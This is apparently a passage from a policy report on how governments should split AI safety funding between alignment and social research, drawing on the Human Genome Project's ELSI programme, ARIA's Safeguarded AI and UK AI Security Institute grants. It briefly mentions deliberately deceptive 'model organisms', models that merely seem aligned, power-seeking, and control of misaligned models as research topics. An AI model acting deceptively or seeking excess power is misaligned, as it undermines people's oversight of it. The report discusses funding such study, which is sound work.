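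Fox compares alignment research with regulation and doesn't discuss social research. But social research, such as a study of caseworkers, needs no new law either, so blocked regulation is a reason to fund both. Companies' neglect of unprofitable research is another reason to fund both, since a company bears little of the harm from either a catastrophe or a wrongly refused benefit. The case for putting alignment *first* therefore depends mostly on urgency, along with Fox's hope that national security will keep the subject out of party politics.

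### Choosing alignment research that companies neglect

Even a government that accepts the urgency should not fund all alignment research equally. Guest and colleagues point out that alignment also makes AI products more useful. For example, training on human ratings makes a model better at refusing harmful requests and at summarising documents, and customers will pay for better summaries. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to do this work themselves.

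Additionality matters here because public money can replace private spending. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government gives £10 million for research on making chatbots follow instructions, and a company then cancels £8 million of similar work. Only £2 million of the research is additional. The other £8 million in effect subsidises the company, which can spend what it saved on anything, including a more capable model. If the government had funded research that no company wanted, nearly all of the £10 million would have been additional.

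Guest and colleagues advise public funders to fund research with the highest ratio of reduced risk to added usefulness. They give three reasons why companies probably neglect such work. A company that spends on safety loses ground to rivals that spend on products. Usefulness is easier to see than risk. And a company may keep much of the profit from AI while the rest of the world bears most of the danger. They haven't measured the size of this last effect.

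Their examples include detecting when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way, preventing models from seeking more power than a task requires, and building "model organisms", which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive in order to study them. But they don't want funders to stick to this list, partly because experts disagree about the ratios. They add that the best projects may already have funding, so a large public programme would have to fund projects with a less favourable ratio. The tenfold increase Fox wants could reach that point quickly.

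### How successful alignment research can do harm

Guest and colleagues also describe four ways in which alignment research can make large-scale risks worse:

- It can speed up AI development, because a better-behaved product earns more money for training the next model.
- It can create false confidence, if a model only seems aligned or a method works on today's models but fails on later ones.
- It can make a system safe enough for its developer to release while it is still too dangerous for everybody else (the "dangerous valley").
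- It can help a bad owner, such as a totalitarian government that wants AI for mass surveillance.

The claims sorter illustrates the dangerous valley. If it put half of all claims in the wrong queue, no manager would install it. If engineers cut the error rate to one in fifty, the agency might save enough on staff to install it. The sorter would then misplace 200 claims a week, so the improvement could leave claimants worse off even though the agency gained.

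David Krueger, a machine learning researcher whom Guest and colleagues thank for help with this idea, calls it the "ditch of danger" in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He imagines a developer who can make a billion dollars from a system that has a one in a million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but the developer's own risk of dying is one in a million, and many people take bigger risks for much less money.

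Critch (2024) goes further in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, arguing that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it and how. An AI system that obeys its user can help that user build a dangerous one. Tools for understanding how a model works internally help developers work faster, which may intensify a race between companies. A truthful system will give true answers to somebody with reckless plans. Critch, an AI researcher himself, does not oppose any of this research, but he wants technical researchers to work out who will use their results and how.

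A reader who commented on *Safety isn't safety without a social model* objected that this depends on one's view of the dangers. If AI is much more likely to destroy the world because nobody managed to specify its goals properly than because it obeys the wrong people, then research on obedience is helpful on average, even if it speeds up AI development and a few people misuse it.

The objection seems right. Critch shows that alignment research isn't guaranteed to help, but a funder only needs to expect that it will do more good than harm. His argument is also a weak reason for a separate social research fund, because he asks technical researchers to do the thinking themselves. It does support asking every applicant for an alignment grant to say who is likely to use the result.

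Krueger's conclusion has larger consequences for a budget. He argues that alignment would still leave a problem of power. If very capable AI systems obey their developers, a few companies become extremely powerful, and if they obey their users, the result may be closer to anarchy. He calls for much more work that supports governance, and says that AI ethics specialists have relevant expertise that people in AI safety hardly understand. Some of this work would still be technical. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counts methods that make a dangerous model harder to steal as technical work that supports governance.

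In a more recent reply, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better methods are not enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them. This is a good reason to study why companies don't use existing safety methods. It is a weaker argument against Fox, who worries mainly about future systems for which no adequate method exists yet.

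Guest and colleagues are confident that funders can avoid most of the harm. But many of their remedies are institutional, such as licences for risky models, outside audits and limits on who may deploy such models. If alignment research does good only with these institutions in place, research on how to make them work raises the value of alignment research.

### What companies and charities already pay for

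A government needs to know what others fund before it can judge what its own money would add. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 per cent of the papers were about better ways to train models on human feedback, and 24 per cent were about working out what happens inside a model. Only one was about model organisms. None was mainly about risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or about keeping a model under control when it may be misaligned.

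Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design (for instance, because somebody has proved how they will behave). That forecast is two years old, and published papers are an imperfect guide to companies' research. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed relevant work at DeepMind on interacting systems. Around 2022, companies also began to restrict what their staff could publish as they turned research into products, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A government could avoid some wasteful duplication by asking companies what they are working on.

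Companies publish much less on what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Only 4 per cent of the company papers dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine, finance or legal liability. Just six concerned AI's influence on behaviour, and none of those covered addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills.

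Commercial motives are only part of the explanation. Universities have no products to protect, but those in the same study did hardly better, at 6 per cent. The study found papers by searching their titles and abstracts for keywords. Strauss and colleagues also point to poor access to data, since companies hold the records of how people use their models.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 1 per cent study people, and 0.8 per cent use evidence from systems in real use. It classes another 4,226 papers as AI ethics, and these involve participants and deployed systems far more often. A government that looked only at work labelled "safety" would conclude that there was almost no social research.

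Charities now fund alignment on a scale that Fox did not foresee. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient's chief executive called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The sum is more than four times the size of the British government's Alignment Project. It also equals 40 per cent of the upper end of Fox's estimate of yearly world spending, though Resolution will presumably take several years to spend it.

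Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical work on alignment, or to find out why the problem is hard. Of the $160 million, $108 million is the base grant, and the rest depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The hiring condition suggests that researchers may be scarcer than money, which would be a problem for Fox's tenfold increase. Two other technical groups have also raised large sums. Stan reports a $36 million grant for Redwood Research, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025.

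Charities give heavily to social questions too, but much of that money does not pay for research. Humanity AI (2026) is a $500 million, five-year programme backed by ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. Its $10 million open call in September 2026 invited nonprofits to propose projects on education, work and culture in which communities set the goals. A union that wins better rules on AI at work could qualify without doing any research. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits, which may spend it as they like on community services, the arts and local journalism.

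OpenAI's own grants come a little closer to social research. In August 2026 the company funded 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*). In November it promised $2 million for a research network on AI and children. The researchers keep control of their conclusions and can publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. The $2 million is for social research in the ordinary sense, but Resolution's grant is 80 times as large.

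Much of the charitable money depends on the value of AI companies. Stan reported that the next wave of it would come once those companies went public, which Anthropic has since done. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One respondent cited an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after such a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. If safety funding still mattered, public money would be especially useful, since a government can keep paying when donors cannot.

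### Splitting a budget of 35

A small invented example shows how other people's spending should affect a government's choice. Let *T* be everyone's total spending on technical research and *S* everyone's total spending on social research, in millions of pounds. Suppose the value of all this research is

*V* = *T*^0.8 × *S*^0.2.

The exponents give technical research four times the weight of social research. Others already spend 60 on technical and 5 on social research, and the government has 35 to add. The best split follows in four steps:

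1. However the government divides its money, the total is 60 + 5 + 35 = 100.
2. One more pound adds 0.8*V*/*T* if it goes to technical research and 0.2*V*/*S* if it goes to social research.
3. At the best split these two gains are equal, since otherwise moving a pound from one side to the other would raise *V*. So 0.8/*T* = 0.2/*S*, which means *T* = 4*S*.
4. With a total of 100, *T* should be 80 and *S* should be 20. Others already provide 60 and 5, so the government should add 20 and 15.

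Social research gets a fifth of all funding but three sevenths of government funding, because other funders have neglected it. The table compares this split with some simpler policies.

| Government's policy | Technical | Social | Value *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to technical research | 35 | 0 | 52.7 |
| Split its own budget 80:20 | 28 | 7 | 59.1 |
| Take account of what others spend | 20 | 15 | 60.6 |
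| Everything to social research | 0 | 35 | 55.3 |

This government loses less than 3 per cent of the value if it ignores other funders, but about 13 per cent if it gives all its money to technical research. Giving all of it to social research would be better than giving it all to technical research.

Now suppose others spend 20 on each. The total is 75, so the ideal division would be 60 for technical research and 15 for social research. But social research already has 20, and the government can't take any of it away, so it should give all 35 to technical research, which brings *T* to 55. Even the last pound is better spent there, because 0.8/55 is larger than 0.2/20.

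A real government may find it hard to tell which case it is in. If it counts everything Humanity AI spends as social research, it may think *S* is large when most of the money went to something else. If it leaves out papers on AI ethics, it may think *S* is smaller than it is.

The formula also requires the right weights, which nobody knows. A supporter of alignment first could reasonably say that 0.8 is too low for technical research. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the government in the first case should give 30 to technical research and 5 to social research. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, it should give all 35 to technical research.

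The formula also assumes that the two kinds of research depend on each other. More of one makes extra spending on the other more valuable, and if either is zero, the total value is zero. This is roughly what Krueger and Critch suggest, although research on one side alone is surely worth something. If the two don't depend on each other, their values add up. With *V* = 0.8*T* + 0.2*S*, a pound of technical research is always worth four times as much as a pound of social research, so all 35 should go to technical research whatever others spend.

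That simple sum assumes that the hundredth million buys as much as the first. If each extra pound buys less than the one before, the best split can move a long way back towards the original one. With *V* = 0.8√*T* + 0.2√*S*, the best split in the first case is about 34 and 1. With *V* = 0.8 ln *T* + 0.2 ln *S*, where returns fall faster, it is 20 and 15 again, because this is the logarithm of the original formula and so has its maximum in the same place. Supporters of spending everything on alignment at these weights therefore have to show both that alignment research is valuable without social research and that extra money for it stays productive as spending grows.

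Finally, the example assumes that other funders don't react. Suppose companies cut their own technical research by 50p for every pound the government spends on it. If the government gives *x* to technical research, the totals become *T* = 60 + 0.5*x* and *S* = 40 − *x*. Under the original formula, the best *x* is 8, which leaves 27 for social research. But if the government chooses technical projects that companies would never have paid for, as Guest and colleagues recommend, companies have nothing to cut, and the best split is again 20 for technical research and 15 for social research.

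## A reserved share for social research in the Human Genome Project and in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

A funder that can't work out the best split between technical and social research can fix one in advance. The American agencies behind the Human Genome Project did this from 1990, with a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI). In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned something similar within Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for AI. Both set aside roughly a twentieth of the money for social research. ELSI researchers mostly studied what would happen to genetic knowledge once scientists had it, whereas ARIA asked its social researchers to help design the technology.

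### A percentage announced at a press conference

In 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, took charge of genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. When a reporter asked him about ethics at a press conference, he promised to spend part of the budget on it. He later told the Academy of Achievement that he had said 3 per cent "without thinking", and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

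The promise surprised even the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH, according to *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst, 1996). Juengst ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994. Two official planning studies had discussed the ethical problems, but nobody had suggested that the project itself pay for research on them. The main worry was that scientists would learn to test for many diseases long before doctors could treat them, and that insurers and employers would use the results to turn people away.

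*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) gives the fullest history. The NIH raised the share of its genome budget reserved for social research from 3 to 5 per cent in 1991, and Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, which funded the rest of the American project, had planned no such share until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, after which it set aside 3 per cent.

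By the end of the 1999 financial year, the NIH's genome institute had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million. The department later closed its programme. The NIH continued its own after scientists finished sequencing the genome in 2003, and spent about $22 million on it in 2020. The NIH programme was still running when Dolan, Cho and Lee (2025) described its latest congress in *ELSIcon2024*.

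### What the grants and the working group could do

Most of the money funded ordinary research grants. The NIH published nine broad topics, from insurance and privacy to the history of eugenics, and researchers proposed projects. Panels of lawyers, philosophers, geneticists and others judged the proposals, and the genome centre's advisory council then reviewed them. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, objected that the NIH assembled different reviewers for each application, so nobody saw the whole portfolio. She also noted that the first awards, worth nearly $900,000, went to eight white men who already specialised in the subject.

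A separate working group advised both agencies. It began with seven members, mostly from genetics, law and ethics. They could suggest research topics, hold workshops, set up task forces and draft policy options. But they were officially temporary consultants, with no power to make rules or require Congress or any agency to respond.

ELSI also could not examine whether the genome project was worth doing. Participants at a 1991 workshop ranked the most important policy questions but did not rank this one. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, thought this reasonable, because a project should not be the funder of an independent judgement of its own priority. That seems right, but it means a reserved share cannot be a government's only source of advice on a technology.

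### Was ELSI cut off from policy?

In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that ELSI had no process for turning its research into recommendations to Congress, and it wanted a separate advisory commission. Hanna made much the same complaint, with cystic fibrosis as her best example.

A new test could identify healthy people who carried the gene for the disease. In late 1991 ELSI gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to study how doctors could offer the test without causing distress or stigma. In August 1992, long before the studies had results, Congress's technology office found that carrier testing was already entering ordinary practice. Hanna concluded that the studies would help clinicians but come too late for the policy debate.

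Juengst replied that genetics raised problems for hospitals, employers, insurers and legislatures, and that no single official channel would reach them all. He called ELSI an "un-commission", a community of independent researchers whose arguments could go to whoever could use them. Juengst had a reason to defend ELSI, but he also pointed out that nearly everyone who complained about the missing channel was arguing for a new national ethics body, and so had a reason to find ELSI inadequate.

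The history of one recommendation gives some support to both of them. In 1991 the working group asked the agency that enforces American job discrimination law to protect people with genetic risks under the new Americans with Disabilities Act. Hanna reported that the agency adopted none of the group's proposals. But ELSI grantees, a Senate committee and the Justice Department kept arguing with it informally, and by April 1995 it had accepted that the act covered genetic tests of job applicants.

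The working group itself did not last. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned and accused Collins's centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied silencing anyone but said the group was not a free-standing commission. He and an official at the Department of Energy then appointed a committee to evaluate the group.

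That body, the Joint NIH/DOE Committee, reported in December 1996 that the working group's task was too broad for any one body, and raised serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence. It recommended that a new committee under the health secretary take over policy, while the research stayed inside the genome project, where it would keep a "realistic connection" with the science. The remaining members of the working group resigned. The health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998, and a successor with a broader remit operated until 2011.

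Dolan and colleagues interpret the evaluation in two ways. Collins may have used it to get rid of a group whose agenda didn't suit the NIH, or it may have moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Both could be true, since the first is about Collins's motive and the second is about the evaluation's effect.

### Was ELSI too dependent on genome scientists?

Some critics suspected that ELSI existed to buy off people who might otherwise make trouble. Andrews reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But a member of the working group told Hanna that Watson had insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the whole project.

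Juengst's defence is that researchers chose their own questions and outside experts judged their grant proposals, so officials had little control over the findings. Several grantees did criticise genome research, and one geneticist remarked that he had never seen another federal science programme fund its own critics. Dorothy Nelkin critically analysed the metaphors that scientists used to promote genome research, and Sahotra Sarkar used the project to study the limits of explaining disease through genes.

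These examples are good evidence that the money did not silence people, but weaker evidence about which studies never got funded. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the grants, and suggested that the NIH's standard type of grant was partly responsible. Dolan and colleagues suspect that the institute's aims also contributed, because an institute that wants patients and doctors to adopt genetic medicine may give low priority to work with no clinical use. They propose a new review of the portfolio to find out.

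The grants were better protected than the working group. The NIH cancelled an ELSI conference grant that reviewers had approved, but the grant was restored after a national controversy. The working group had no similar procedure to rely on when Collins vetoed the anthology.

### What ELSI can fairly take credit for

The best-documented success concerns how geneticists treat the families they study. To find the gene for a disease, researchers often need samples from dozens of relatives. Federal rules on human research did not cover whether they should ask one cousin to recruit another, or whether they could alter a published family tree so that neighbours wouldn't recognise the family.

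Scientists and patients' groups raised these questions at an ELSI conference in February 1991. A second meeting, in June 1992, showed that laboratories had invented their own, contradictory rules. That October, geneticists, ELSI grantees and the NIH office responsible for protecting research subjects met to work out better guidance. The office turned the guidance into a new chapter of the handbook it sends to every American board that approves studies on people. An alliance of about 200 patients' organisations produced a brochure of questions for families to ask. Journal editors condemned disguising family trees, closely following the argument of a philosopher with an ELSI grant.

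Most of this account comes from Juengst, who had an interest in telling it. But Hanna, who was otherwise critical, also singled out the work on family studies as valuable. She credited ELSI with making psychological and social effects a normal part of clinical research on genetic tests. The National Cancer Institute soon took up the idea.

The questions about family studies were not on the working group's list of priorities or the NIH's list of topics, so a funder that paid only for answers to its own questions would have missed them.

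ELSI's influence on legislation is harder to judge. Its insurance task force proposed in 1993 that nobody should lose health cover because of any information about their health, genetic or otherwise. The Clinton administration put the recommendations into its health bill, which failed in Congress. Congress passed a narrower law in 2008, which forbids health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)*.

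Dolan and colleagues list this law among the concrete results of ELSI research. The claim has some support, because the working group had pressed for protection at work since 1991 and helped to run workshops on genetic discrimination in the mid-1990s. But the ELSI programme funds the centre where Dolan works, and many others were working on the problem, including Congress's technology office and the insurance industry.

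The 2008 law also departs from the task force's advice, because it depends on a distinction between genetic and other health information that the task force thought was becoming indefensible and that policy should abandon. ELSI probably helped to keep attention on the subject and supplied experts and arguments, but nobody seems to have shown that Congress would have done nothing without it.

### ARIA's sociotechnical track

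Safeguarded AI began with a plan for "gatekeepers", AI systems that check what other AI systems propose to do. A gatekeeper needs a mathematical model of some part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a way to prove that a proposed action meets the specification. For example, if an AI system proposed rerouting electricity across a national grid, the gatekeeper would allow it only with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a major blackout stays below one in 100,000.

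Somebody has to choose a figure such as one in 100,000 (an invented example) and decide whether an hour without power at a hospital is worse than a day without it at a factory, because mathematics can't settle either question. Engineers need these decisions before they can write the specification, so social research is part of the technical work in such a programme.

The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. This is 5.8 per cent of the programme's £59 million. A second phase would add £1 million for studies of the technology's effects on society, which would bring the share to 7.5 per cent. Unlike the American 5 per cent, neither figure has a law behind it. The call invited work on five questions:

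- How can the people affected by a system deliberate about which risks are acceptable?
- If they can't agree, what voting or bargaining rule should combine their preferences?
- How can society govern these systems legitimately? (One idea was to adapt a chart from nuclear safety that shows how often accidents of each size may happen.)
- How can an organisation that develops such AI be made to take account of risks to outsiders?
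- How should society share the gains and protect people who lose their jobs?

ARIA said it would judge the projects by their ability to shape the design and use of Safeguarded AI. By that standard, a careful study that influenced neither would presumably count as a failure, whereas the NIH would have accepted a good book as a success. ARIA named four kinds of output: mathematical theories, algorithms, decision-making rules that an organisation could legally adopt, and philosophical or strategic insights.

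ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page introduces the six teams it chose:

| Team | Subject |
|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI (Cullen O'Keefe) | AI systems that obey the law |
| Meaning Alignment Institute (Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe) | Building a research field around better formal models of society |
| Centre for Future Generations (Alex Petropoulos) | Using AI to help govern organisations that do advanced AI research |
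| University of Birmingham (Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe) with the CISPA Helmholtz Center (Yang Zhang) | Verifying that AI is safe without exposing private information |
| University of Warwick (Markus Brill) | Combining different people's preferences about safety |
| AI & Democracy Foundation (Aviv Ovadya) | Using deliberation to write specifications for AI |

Several of these are far from the fieldwork that many people associate with social research. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, Giacobbe also leads one of the programme's mathematical theory projects. ARIA reserved the money for a subject, and researchers with technical skills could win some of it. This makes the results more likely to fit the rest of the programme, but leaves less money for people who study how institutions behave in practice.

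### The change of direction in 2025

The programme's largest planned award was £18 million for a new non-profit that would build the machine learning parts of the gatekeeper. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, makes a sensible argument about additionality: AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon exist anyway.

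Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple, set out the programme's new thesis in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million went to software tools that let AI agents produce mathematically checked work. The sociotechnical track survived as part of the tools section, but the cancellation removed some of its intended users. ARIA had suggested that the social researchers' mathematical theories could help train the AI that verified safety, and that the non-profit could write the researchers' decision-making rules into its bylaws. Without the non-profit, Petropoulos's project on governing AI research organisations presumably lost its most obvious first user, though other laboratories could still use its results.

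Ammann assigns three sets of questions to the track. The first concerns whose preferences go into a specification, and the second concerns how institutions can stay accountable. The third concerns how a regulator or company can trust a proof that somebody else produced, perhaps without seeing the private information behind it. This third set was not among the main questions in the 2024 call, but it closely resembles the Birmingham project. The team may have persuaded ARIA that the problem mattered, or Ammann may have been describing work that ARIA had already funded.

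The second phase had not opened by 3 December 2026, when the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed only a cybersecurity call as open. ARIA had expected to invite applications for the second phase around late 2026, so the call may just be late. But Ammann described the tools section as "fully funded" in May and did not mention a second phase. The programme ends in late 2027, so a call now would leave researchers about a year at most. If ARIA drops the second phase, the social share stays at 5.8 per cent and the track loses the part meant to study effects on society.

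The first phase was due to finish around September 2026. No evaluation of the six projects seems to be public yet, so it is still unclear whether the software uses any of their ideas.

### Changing the technical work or commenting on it

ELSI researchers changed how geneticists recruited families, asked for consent and published results, but not what the genome project built, which most of them weren't trying to change.

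They came closer to stopping a related project, the Human Genome Diversity Project, which proposed to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in 1993, a historian with ELSI funding correctly predicted that it would provoke political opposition in poorer countries. Juengst reports that the NIH and the Department of Energy then held back from supporting it. However, the agencies had not yet committed themselves to the Diversity Project, as they had to the genome project, so it was much easier to refuse.

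On paper, ARIA's social researchers have more influence over the technology than the Human Genome Project's did. A voting rule that Brill devises could become part of the software that combines people's safety preferences, without a court or regulator getting involved. But the technical teams would have to choose to use it, and ARIA's funding call said only that social researchers "may work in collaboration" with them, depending on the project.

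The social researchers also seem to have had no part in the biggest technical decision so far, the cancellation of the £18 million award. Dalrymple says four people took part, all of whom worked for ARIA, and he doesn't mention consulting the technical teams either. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had come to look less likely. Social scientists might have helped with that political forecast, but she does not say whether any did.

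ELSI's success with family studies depended on more than geneticists' goodwill. The researchers persuaded an office that interprets federal rules, journal editors who could refuse a paper, and patients who could refuse to take part. Any of these could obstruct the work of a geneticist who ignored the advice. ARIA's teams can influence the design more directly, but they have nobody comparable to support them.

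A funder could combine the two. If a programme were building the claims sorter, its social researchers could set one of the tests that the software must pass before the engineers receive their next payment. They might study how many eligible claimants give up after being asked for more evidence, and propose a limit. The engineers would have to meet the limit unless they challenged it successfully. Adding such a test would slow the work down, and a badly chosen one could waste a lot of money, so the funder would need someone to hear appeals.

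### Should a funder reserve a share?

The most persuasive argument for a reserved share is that it can create a field of research. According to Dolan and colleagues, policymakers before ELSI had almost no research to consult on the social effects of a new technology. Proposals for social research might well have done badly in open competition with genetics. When Watson described his plans to the directors of the NIH's institutes in 1990, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists.

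A share required by law also lasts. ELSI survived a change of director, the loss of its working group and the end of the genome project itself. ARIA's track survived a change of direction in its programme, but only because the people in charge chose to keep it. Lasting funding matters to a young sociologist deciding whether to spend five years learning genetics. In 2020, about 18 per cent of the ELSI budget went on training.

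One objection to a reserved share is that the percentage is arbitrary. Watson made his up on the spot, and other countries then chose similar ones. In 2001 the Netherlands set aside 4 per cent of a €189 million genomics budget, and Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes give between 2 and 5 per cent. If each had calculated the need, the percentages would probably have differed more. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, called a split of 95 to 5 "absurd" and asked, also without offering a calculation, why it shouldn't be 50:50.

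A minimum can also turn into a maximum, because officials who have met the legal requirement have little reason to go further. Watson suggested in 1991 that ELSI's share might reach 10 per cent by 1996, but from 2018 to 2021 it stayed between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent.

A percentage also ties funding for social research to the cost of the technology, which may have little to do with its effects. At five per cent, a £2 million project would yield £100,000 for social research, even if it produced a system that sorts claims in every benefits office in the country. A £500 million supercomputer would yield £25 million, which may be more than social researchers can use well.

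Money for one technology can draw scholars away from other subjects. When somebody asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, he replied that it was more likely to distort bioethics. Dolan and colleagues cite a more recent argument that the focus on new technologies harms people of colour, because it takes attention away from health problems that matter more to them. A government could reduce this effect by adding new money instead of moving existing social research funds, but it can't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers.

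The last objection is that technical researchers may treat the reserved share as somebody else's responsibility. Hanna quotes Judith Swazey's warning that scientists might see ELSI as a politically necessary but irrelevant appendage. The review in 2000 still found some scientists indifferent or hostile. Dobbe has the same worry about AI safety when he criticises separate working groups for technical and social measures.

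Most of these faults have partial remedies. A funder can review the percentage every few years, set it according to how many people will use the technology, or require some of the money to go to joint projects. The case for creating a field, though, is weaker for AI than it was for genetics in 1990, since researchers published more than 4,000 papers on AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. These researchers often lack access to the systems and to the engineers who build them, and a reserved share provides that access only if the funder makes it a condition of the technical grants.

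## The UK AI Security Institute's grants for systemic safety and for alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute has run separate competitions for work on institutions and work on models, whereas the NIH reserved a share of one budget. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it announced the Systemic AI Safety Grants, which funded research on protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of AI. The Alignment Project followed in 2025. Applicants to both had similar chances of being funded, but alignment researchers competed for at least six times as much money as systemic researchers received.

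### Money announced and money awarded

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched the systemic safety grants programme at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, offered "up to" that sum. Donelan argued that Britain now had a system for testing models and should next make AI safe across society. One suggested project was to curb fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them rather than on the models that make them.

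The institute then awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, a total of at most £4 million out of the £8.5 million in the headline. The remaining £4.5 million or more was presumably for the larger awards that the government had said might follow.

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and new backers added £12 million in February 2026. It is less clear how much of the £27 million went to the first 60 projects. That February, ministers called the money "available" and promised a second round, which suggests that some was left over. But the UK AI Security Institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had awarded over £27 million to "over 60" projects in the first round. OpenAI had also said that its contribution would pay for more projects in the round then under way, which fits the institute's later statement.

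| | Systemic grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money announced | Up to £8.5 million | Over £15 million, later over £27 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | 60 |
| Success rate, all applicants | Under 6.7% | Under 7.5% |
| Success rate, shortlisted applicants | 24% | 59% |
| Average award | At most £200,000 | About £450,000, if the 60 projects shared £27 million |

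The £450,000 average may include computing credits as well as cash. Amazon's cloud computing business offered up to £5 million in credits at the launch. If the £27 million includes all of those credits, the average cash award is about £367,000.

### Who wrote the questions and who chose the winners

Applicants to the systemic programme largely set their own questions. The AI Safety Institute wanted to "crowdsource ideas" about the problems AI would cause, including from groups it knew little about. Researchers could study how frontier AI might endanger some part of society over the next two to five years, gather data needed for a response, or test a remedy. They had to show that their proposals were innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable.

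More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, managed this stage. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist, and the institute picked the 20 winners. The institute had considered a partial lottery, but its account of the selection doesn't mention one.

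For the Alignment Project, the institute wrote the questions first and then looked for people to answer them. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest.
2. "Research sponsors" from the institute judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. A proposal had to pass on all five.
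3. Each shortlisted team spent about three weeks improving its plan and budget with a sponsor.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications.
5. A selection board made the final decisions.

Outside reviewers made the first cut in the systemic programme and passed more than a quarter of applicants. In the Alignment Project, the institute's own experts made the first cut and passed only about one applicant in eight. The timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed them one week between the deadline and the first results, which for 800 applications means 160 every working day. The institute had probably expected fewer. Colleagues of the people who wrote the agenda are likely to favour proposals that resemble it when they have to read quickly.

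Teams shortlisted for alignment grants had a good chance of being funded, partly because the fund grew late in the process. At £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have funded only about 33 projects, a third of the shortlist.

Neither set of criteria included additionality, meaning whether the grant would fund work that would not happen otherwise. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund, announced in March 2025, did give priority to such work (UK government, 2025). An economist with no previous interest in AI would probably pass this test more easily than an established alignment group with several donors.

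### What the 20 systemic projects study

The institute grouped its systemic awards under seven headings but did not assign each project to one. The rough grouping below is based on the projects' titles.

| Subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sectors and learning from failures | 7 | Medicine, courts, investment, driverless vehicles, hazardous industry |
| Security of AI infrastructure | 3 | AI agents on computers and in telecom networks |
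| Work and workers | 3 | Maritime operators, local government, union members |
| False information | 2 | Disinformation during security incidents |
| Privacy | 2 | Wearable devices, locating people from photographs |
| How AI agents interact | 2 | Competition and cooperation between agents |
| Help with difficult decisions | 1 | "AI and Hard Choices" |

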